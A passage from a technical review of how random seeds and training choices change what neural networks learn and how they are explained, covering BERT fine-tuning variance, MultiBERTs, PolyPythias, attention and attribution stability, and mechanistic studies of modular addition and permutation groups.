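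Even so, they think their method understates the problem, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices. Researchers also choose an optimizer, a batch size, a learning rate and a way of drawing the starting weights, often by convention. Other choices might produce networks that score just as well but behave differently in still other ways. New seeds are enough to check a claim about one training recipe, but checking a claim about what any reasonable network learns from a certain dataset requires varying the rest of the recipe too.

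### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

The most extreme result came a year earlier, from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier. On MNLI, the standard benchmark for this task, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

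They then used HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table lists the five kinds of HANS sentence pair for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Conclusion that does not follow | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
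| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

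Chance errors on individual test questions can't explain this variation. When the subject and object are swapped, scores have a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. If runs differed only by independent errors on each sentence, a spread that large would require a test of about five sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are about equally good on MNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches.

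By contrast, all 100 runs fail on the passive sentences in the last row. A researcher with only one model could not have known that the recipe consistently produces the failure on passives, while the failure on swapped subjects varies with the seed. The shared failure could come from the fine-tuning data or from the pretrained weights that all the runs had in common, and the experiment doesn't show which. McCoy and colleagues expected still more variation if someone also repeated the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, and found that HANS scores differed systematically between pretraining runs as well as between fine-tunings of the same run.

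### The MultiBERTs and PolyPythias

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so much of the later work relies on two public collections.

The 25 MultiBERTs are all reproductions of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. For five of them, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 snapshots each, taken during training. The training recipe is close to the original BERT's but not identical. The original beats all 25 reproductions on a benchmark of paired questions and does worse than all of them on a reading-comprehension benchmark. If a finding about the original BERT doesn't recur in the MultiBERTs, the difference in recipe could be responsible rather than the seed.

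The collection shows the same pattern of stable accuracy and unstable bias. On a pronoun test, accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the correlation with occupational gender statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and the Multi-Bootstrap showed a clear improvement (p = 0.001). But the correlation still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 among the models given this training. Someone who compared one of them with a model from another seed that hadn't been given it could have concluded that the extra training made the bias worse.

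PolyPythias covers models that predict the next token, as today's large language models do. It has ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 154 snapshots per run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size reached similar average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

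where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Each run's answers were compared with those of one reference run of the same size. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

If all four options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Two models that each got 60% right and made independent mistakes would have a kappa of only about 0.22. So the runs agree more than their accuracy alone would explain, but a large minority of their answers still depends on the seed. The early peak in agreement is probably misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed early in training because they were all choosing the same wrong answers.

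Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probability distributions of five of the ten runs at each model size. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly become more alike as they learn how common each word is. They then diverge until about step 2,000, when they are starting to use context, and slowly converge again afterwards. Their predictions improve throughout, even while the runs diverge. The larger models converge faster in the last phase, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

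The models agree most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, the trained models disagree more than they did before training, when all of them gave every token almost the same probability. An explanation of how a model handles common function words may therefore be more likely to recur across seeds than one about rare names, although Fehlauer and colleagues measured only the models' outputs.

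Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was unusually far from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that statistics of the weights in these runs became abnormal long before accuracy worsened. These statistics were not very useful as an early warning, however, because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A researcher who had trained only one of these two models could not have known that it was unusual.

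### Evidence from newer models

Larger models are rarely retrained with a new seed. Even fine-tuning is seldom repeated with several seeds, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes in a study of cognitive biases that uses three. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which harmful prompts one-billion-parameter models refuse. The correlation was 0.98 between two safety trainings of the same base model, 0.81 between base models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.78 between base models trained on different data. By this measure, changing only the pretraining seed would produce most of the difference seen between models trained on different data.

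Seed variation also affects claims that one model is better than another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated such claims for medical imaging, assuming a standard deviation of one point between seeds. A claim based on a one-point lead was very likely to be false, however large the test set, and a claim was safe only if the lead exceeded three points. Their figure for seed variation comes from small datasets, so their results may be too pessimistic for large ones.

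"Underspecification" now has a second meaning, which can confuse a literature search. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), for example, uses it for programming tasks whose descriptions leave out necessary details. That problem is in the prompt and can arise with a single model.

### From behaviour to internals

Two networks that give different outputs for the same input must differ internally, but a small internal difference can produce a large difference in behaviour. For example, a model might add 1.0 to its score for "follows" when two sentences share their words, and subtract 0.9 when the subject and object have changed places. The total for a swapped pair is +0.1, so the model wrongly predicts "follows" every time. If training had ended with 1.1 instead of 0.9, it would get every swapped pair right. The two models have the same mechanism and differ only in the strength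 of one connection.

The 100 BERTs probably differ by more than this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites an analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the models by whether their weights lie in the same low-loss region. The groups almost exactly matched the split between models that succeed on the word-overlap sentences and models that fail. In the imaginary example, both versions would be in the same region, because one could move from 0.9 to 1.1 without passing through worse models. The finding therefore makes a single shifted threshold less likely, though it doesn't identify the mechanism in either group.

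Equal behaviour is even weaker evidence that two models use the same method. They may agree only on the inputs that someone tested, as the BERT models did on MNLI. Even if they agreed on every input, they could still use different methods. For example, one program can square a whole number $n$ by multiplying it by itself, and another by adding up the first $n$ odd numbers.

Hidden differences can also surface during later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of one pretraining run that differ only in their final stretch of data. They behaved similarly after supervised fine-tuning, but identical preference training then eroded the safety behaviour of one branch more than that of the other. The result shows that models can score alike at one stage and still differ internally, but because the branches differed in data rather than seed, it doesn't show how often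 reruns with different seeds produce such hidden differences.

Comparing behaviour is therefore an easy way to rule out some runs that a proposed mechanism doesn't describe. An explanation of how one BERT handles swapped subjects and objects can't describe the runs that get all of those sentences wrong. If every run succeeds, the explanation may or may not carry over, and the researcher has to examine the models' internals.

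A similar distinction appears in research on the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many nearly equally good models for one problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates disagreement in predictions from disagreement in which input features the models rely on. Disagreement in predictions has received far more attention, but *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that equally good models often yield conflicting importance scores for the same feature.

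## Attention weights and input attributions in retrained classifiers

Many explanations of a classifier consist only of importance scores, so it matters when those scores conflict. Each part of the input, such as each word of a movie review, gets a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the prediction. Researchers call these numbers attributions and usually compute them from a single trained network. In 2019, a dispute about attention weights, one kind of attribution, raised the question of how much retraining the network changes them.

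Most of the models in the dispute were LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word and produce a vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. An attention layer gives each position a positive weight $\alpha_t$. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Many papers displayed the weights as a heatmap and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

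### The attention dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed only the attention weights of a trained model. They searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006.

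They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \beta_t}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they give weight to entirely different words. For a three-word text, the divergence between the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is 0.31. In most datasets, Jain and Wallace found many texts for which they could replace the original weights with ones that diverged from them by close to 0.69, without changing the prediction.

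The likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information between positions. The vector at "was" can already contain the information that "waste" occurs nearby, so the model can read it from either place. Attention agreed much better with other measures of importance in simpler models that process each word separately. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, was between 0.65 and 0.81 for these models, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM classifiers.

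Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately, so there might be no trained model that would produce them. They also hadn't shown how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, which made it hard to judge whether their alternatives were unusual.

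Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same procedure but different starting weights, and measured how much their attention weights differed from the original model's on each test text. On SST, a collection of short movie-review sentences, the weights hardly differed. On Diabetes, where the model predicts from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient has diabetes, the result depended on the class. For patients without diabetes, attention differed greatly even between ordinary reruns, so the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there are unsurprising.

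This comparison makes the adversarial result less striking, but it doesn't make the heatmaps more trustworthy. If reruns highlight different words in the summary of a patient without diabetes, a heatmap from one run can't support a claim about what the training recipe learns. Jain and Wallace's results suggest why the classes differ. A few words identify patients who have diabetes, and moving attention away from those words changes the prediction, but no comparable words indicate that a patient doesn't have the disease.

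Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to serve as adversaries. Each one had to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention away, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ is the original model. TVD is the difference in predicted probability, KL is another measure of the distance between attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. The table shows the best adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4. F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and "equal weights" is a model that must give every word the same attention.

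| Dataset | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Difference in prediction | Attention distance (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |

With $\lambda = 0$, an adversary is trained only to match the original model's predictions, and its attention was 0.04 to 0.10 from the original. The distances in the table are far larger, so models with quite different attention and nearly the same predictions exist. But moving attention further from the original usually reduced accuracy more than expected from Jain and Wallace's method.

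On SST, attention varies little across seeds, yet an adversary can change it almost arbitrarily, and the model performs nearly as well with equal weights. Training reliably produces the same attention pattern even though the task doesn't require it. The seed baseline is therefore limited, because an explanation can vary little across seeds and still point to something the model could easily do without.

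Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights are informative outside the model that produced them, by using the weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones.

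*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large distance can't show whether an adversary has found a misleading explanation or a second good one, unless one already knows which explanations are plausible. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

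### Other attributions across seeds

Other kinds of explanation are also unstable. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten copies of each classifier, mostly on the same datasets, and compared explanations from attention, gradients and LIME. LIME alters the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. All three kinds of explanation varied with the seed, and on average 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between runs. Experiments with 100 seeds on three of the datasets gave similar results for attention.

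That is far from random, since the study compares the top 20% of words, and two random selections of that size would differ by 80% to 90%, depending on how one counts. Attention again varied least on SST and most on Diabetes, but the Diabetes texts are about 100 times longer, which leaves more room for differences.

Madhyastha and Jain average the network's weights during training to reduce variation across seeds. Their method updates a running average after every batch and starts each new pass through the data from that average. A variant updates the average only after unusually large changes in the weights. The methods reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average, and in one comparison they reduced the divergence between attention patterns by about 60%. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, but for one type of network on the Diabetes dataset it fell from 87.4%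 to 85.9%. The networks that agree more were trained differently from the original ones.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, extended the question to transformers. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles. To rule out differences in quality, they kept the 100 most accurate models, which scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a range that chance could explain. They also used only texts that all the models classified the same way. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output, dividing the prediction among the parts of each layer until every word has a share.

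For two short news texts, the correlations between explanations from different seeds were only 0.15 and 0.42. On another article, punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks had high scores under two seeds, while political nouns such as "government" and "European Union" had high scores under a third. A reader who saw only one of these heatmaps would form a definite idea of how the classifier works, but that idea would depend heavily on the seed.

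Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied models for credit and insurance decisions, where a rejected applicant may be owed an explanation. They used Shapley values, which measure how much the prediction changes on average when the model learns one more fact about the applicant. For a model $f$ with $M$ input features, the value of feature $k$ is

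$$\phi_k(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \not\ni k}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\mathbb{E}\big[f(u_{S\cup\{k\}}) - f(u_S)\big]$$

where $u_S$ is an input that takes the features in $S$ from the applicant and the rest from a randomly drawn reference person.

They trained the best design for each dataset 100 times, changing only the seed, and explained the predictions for 1,000 people. For comparison, they used the best 36 of 1,224 models that differed in design as well as seed. The table gives the probability that two models disagree about a person's five most important features, and the probability that one of those features raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

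| Dataset | Different top five, new seed | Opposite direction, new seed | Different top five, mixed designs | Opposite direction, mixed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 67% | 9% | 90% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 47% | 10% | 70% | 29% |
| Safe Driver | 61% | 0.6% | 89% | 24% |

The "top five" measure is strict, since a single changed feature or sign counts as disagreement. The direction of a feature's effect is much more stable when only the seed changes, especially on Safe Driver, but much less stable when the design also varies. If a bank keeps the model's design fixed, telling an applicant which way a feature counted is therefore more reliable than listing the five main reasons.

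On two of the three datasets, how unstable a prediction was had hardly any relation to how unstable its explanation was. A prediction depends on the network's output at one point, while an attribution depends on how that output changes around the point. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

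### Unreliable methods or different models

Low agreement between seeds could mean that the explanation method is unreliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) takes this view and uses agreement between training runs as a reliability score. Agreement was generally low, even though the models gave the same answer to most inputs. The paper concludes that standard attribution methods are inadequate for speech.

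Explanations may differ between retrained models because the models rely on different inputs. Suppose that each applicant in the training data has an income score, $a$, equal to their savings score, $b$. One model learns $2a$ and another learns $2b$. Their predictions are identical for these applicants, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and each gradient correctly describes its own model. Brunet and colleagues show that in linear models, strongly correlated features make contradictory explanations more likely. They also note that a faithful explanation should change when the model does.

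For some methods, disagreement between explanations is enough to show that the models differ. Gradients and exact Shapley values depend only on a model's input–output function, so two models that agree on every possible input must get the same explanation. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, and the usual estimates depend on a random sample of feature subsets. Brunet and colleagues reused the same sample for every model, so the disagreements they found come from differences between the models, though these may be differences in how the models respond to combinations of features that no real applicant has. Attention weights and LRP depend on a network's internal structure, so they can differ even between models that agree on every input.

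Rerunning an explanation method on a fixed model helps show how much of the variation in importance scores comes from the method itself. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes five models per online course that predicted students' success about equally well. Changing the model seed moved the importance scores much more than changing the seed of the explanation method, so random noise in the method does not explain most of the variation. This check cannot detect a method that gives the same wrong scores every time, and rerunning LRP always gives identical scores because it has no random element.

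A more direct experiment is to swap explanations between two models, A and B, that classify a text the same way. The experimenter deletes the five words that scored highest for A and records how much each model's confidence drops, then repeats this with B's top five words and with five random words.

If each model is damaged most by deleting the words listed in its own explanation, the models rely on different inputs and the explanations identify them correctly. If deleting either list damages both models equally, and more than deleting random words does, the models probably use all of these words and each explanation is incomplete. If the words in a model's own explanation matter no more than random ones, the method has failed. A better-than-random result is only a minimum, since *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found such results even for untrained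 networks. Deleting words can also produce unnatural text, so replacing them with plausible alternatives would be a useful second version of the test.

Another approach is to build a task with a known answer. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on ten-word sentences that differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James". They selected 100 models with 100% accuracy. LRP gave a high score only to the name, and the explanations were almost identical across seeds. Low agreement on harder tasks therefore can't be due to LRP alone.

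They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the label. For sentences without "John", the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. If explanations consist of a shared part plus independent noise, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two single models. Every model still had to detect whether "John" was there, so the models almost certainly relied on the same fact. Their explanations disagreed because LRP can only score words that are present, and so couldn't show that "John" was absent. The patients without diabetes in the attention dispute may be a natural example of the same problem.

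Both causes are therefore real, and which one dominates depends on the task. The evidence is mixed for the news and opinion articles. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) compared normal fine-tuning of CamemBERT with training only the final classifier on top of the frozen model. They kept the seven words that scored highest for each model in one short text. Across the 100 frozen models, these included only ten different words, while across the fully fine-tuned models they included most of the text. The explanation method was the same, so the extra variation must come from the additional weights that training changes. It is still unclear whether the fine-tuned models rely on different words or LRP is too sensitive to differences that hardly affect their behaviour.

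### Averaging explanations

If explanations vary from seed to seed, researchers can train several models and average their explanations. For gradients and Shapley values, the result is exactly the explanation of a combined model that averages the models' predictions, because both are linear in the model function $f$.

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this on five financial datasets in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights, grouped them into separate ensembles and compared the ensembles' explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the median probability that two explanations had the same top five features with the same signs rose from 50% for single models to 95% for the larger ensembles. On HELOC, a home-loan dataset, it rose from 0% to about 40% with 12 models.

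They reached about the same level on HELOC with only two trained models, by adding small random changes to the weights and including networks on a low-loss path between the two. The ensembles were also generally more accurate than single models.

The number of models required depends on how much their explanations have in common. If the average correlation between two single explanations is $r$, and the differences between them are independent noise, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $n$ models is

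$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Reaching 0.9 would take about 50 models for the CamemBERT text with $r = 0.15$ and about 13 for the text with $r = 0.42$. But with enough models, the average explanation becomes stable for any training recipe, whether or not the noise assumption holds. This is true even if the individual models fall into two groups that do entirely different things.

The main objection to averaging is that the mean explanation may describe few or none of the models. In the loan example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which suggests a model that uses income and savings equally, although neither model does. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert construct a similar case, in which two pairs of explanations have the same mean, but in one pair neither explanation resembles it. An average over the CamemBERT heatmaps could highlight both punctuation and political nouns, even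 if few of the models use both.

The objection doesn't apply if the bank uses the ensemble to make decisions, because the ensemble computes $a + b$ and (1, 1) is the right explanation for it. If the bank uses only the first model but shows applicants the average explanation, it is giving them a stable explanation of a system that didn't assess them.

Averages can also be useful for claims about a dataset or a training recipe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their importance across a whole dataset and compares the rankings of different models. The correlations between rankings were stable across seeds for two image classifiers, even though individual heatmaps are known to be unstable.

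When the models disagree, reporting the disagreement is often more informative. Bogaert and colleagues plot the range of scores for each word over all 100 models. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) constructs a set of explanations that contains, with high probability, the explanation of the unknown true model behind the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) mentions another proposal, consensus partial orders, which can rank one feature above another only where the models agree. In the loan example, such an order would leave income and savings unranked, because the two models rank them in opposite orders.

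## Small networks trained many times

Disagreements between the heatmaps of retrained classifiers are hard to interpret because nobody knows how those classifiers work. Networks trained on tiny artificial tasks avoid much of this difficulty, because the task has a known mathematical structure and researchers can sometimes read a network's whole algorithm from its weights. Retraining them also takes little compute. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) could use 200 seeds for every model size because training a small transformer to add long numbers took at most six hours on one GPU.

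### Adding on a circle

The best-studied task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p = 7$, 5 + 4 gives 2. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts how Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of all pairs, and it eventually got the other 70% right too. They found that the transformer places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

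Suppose that $p = 7$ and that the network spaces the numbers evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the position of 2. The network can also use a circle on which each step is two or three times as large. The size of the step is called the frequency, $k$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of a candidate answer $c$ is

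$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The table gives the scores for 5 + 4.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone ranks the right answer first, but by only 0.38 over the runners-up. Using both increases the lead to 1.60, which is why networks use several frequencies.

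Frequencies 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, would give the same lead. Nothing in the task favours one pair of frequencies over another, so the choice depends on the random starting weights and the random selection of training examples. For $p = 59$ there are 29 frequencies, which can form 3,654 sets of three. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one network with this $p$ that uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks from four seeds on addition with $p = 113$ and $p = 118$, and report that each network has its own set of frequencies. An explanation that lists the frequencies therefore applies to one network, while the more general explanation that the network adds by combining waves of a few frequencies may apply to many.

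### Clock and Pizza

Adding angles this way requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Attention can multiply, since it scales information from one position by a weight that depends on another position. To see what happens when a network can't use attention like this, Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's normal attention weights with constant ones and called the share of normal attention the attention rate.

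With normal attention, they found the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. With constant attention, the network can only add the two points together, and they found a different algorithm, the Pizza:

1. The network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as before.
2. It averages the two points. The result lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a + b$.
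3. It doubles the angle of that line to find the answer. This needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and ordinary hidden units compute absolute values easily.

The average of two points is short when they are nearly opposite each other, so the score gets an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

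With $p = 7$ and frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for the neighbours 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 0 and 3. At frequency 2, the factor for 0 and 3 rises to 0.90, so a second circle can handle well the pairs that the first handles badly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but when they kept three, it was 91.4%. The Clock network scored 100% with three. For single circles of the Pizza network, the formula with the extra factor explained 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

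Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm depends largely on the training recipe. Networks with a high attention rate tend to learn the Clock, and those with a low rate tend to learn the Pizza. Wider networks need a higher attention rate before the Clock becomes more common. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. They also think that some networks near the boundary use both algorithms, on different circles. Because they drew a new attention rate for every run, their experiment doesn't show how often a new seed alone would change the algorithm.

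Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. These figures weaken the claim in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that circular structure is a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if the main directions of its embeddings matched pure waves almost perfectly, so some of the excluded networks may be close to circular.

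Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They trained hundreds of one-layer networks and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. Before its activation function, each neuron computes approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \psi)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the inputs and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If $\phi = \psi$ in every neuron, the group receives only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps information about both points separately. The shifts nearly always matched, with constant attention and with normal attention. They also matched in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude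 that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Only an architecture that feeds the two embeddings into separate inputs produced unrelated shifts.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes both kinds of network more abstractly. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough set of evenly spaced numbers, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. In the Pizza network, for example, neurons with frequency 15 respond to about every fourth number. (Frequency 15 is the same as 44 when $p = 59$, because the circle merely runs in the opposite direction.)

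The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared do behave differently in one respect. The correct answer's score depends strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much two networks must differ to count as using different algorithms. The same question arises whenever someone reports that a mechanism recurs across seeds.

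### Composing permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Chughtai and colleagues studied several other groups, mainly the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to predict the result of applying one after the other.

A representation of a group assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a different representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiply them and compare the result with the matrix of every candidate answer $c$. Each candidate's score is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is highest when $c = ab$.

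Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. But the representations the networks learned varied. The group of reorderings of five objects has six basic representations that a network could usefully learn. One is a single number that shows whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, two use 4×4 matrices, two use 5×5 matrices and one uses 6×6 matrices. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned two representations, typically the single number and a particular one of the 4×4 representations. Some learned more, and some used 5×5 matrices, which was unexpected because smaller ones are enough. No network learned the 6×6 representation. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary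 way.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture but reached a different explanation. In one of their examples, each half of a neuron's input takes one of five values, the first half depending on the first reordering and the second half on the second. The two halves cancel if and only if the combined reordering sends object 1 to position 5. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer. In this explanation, the network sorts reorderings into sets instead of multiplying matrices. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, with reconciling the two explanations.

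Training with more seeds couldn't have settled this disagreement, because the same regularities in the weights recur from run to run and both teams could point to them. A finding can replicate in every network even if its description of the computation is wrong, so retraining can't replace testing the explanation itself.

Jeong and colleagues calculated from the group alone, before training, where a network's embeddings should end up. For the five-object group, the calculation leaves two equally small candidates, corresponding to the two 4×4 representations. Training favoured the same one with all 20 seeds. By the formula for findings that recur in every run, the true rate for their recipe is 86% or more. Every network memorized its training pairs within 390 steps, but the step at which it could handle new pairs varied widely, from 27,600 to 160,500.

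The choice between the candidates was also easy to change deliberately. A random start places about 13% of the embedding in each candidate's subspace. When Jeong and colleagues raised the share for the candidate that usually lost to 15%, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18% it won in all ten. Ordinary seeds evidently don't vary this share enough to change the outcome. Chughtai and colleagues found more variety, perhaps partly because they counted every representation that contributed even slightly to the output. Their result and the 20 identical outcomes suggest that the main variant can be quite predictable under one training recipe, while the minor ones are less so.

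### Runs that fall into clusters

All these networks solve their task, whichever variant they learn. Some other small tasks are underspecified, and the runs form separate clusters according to how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

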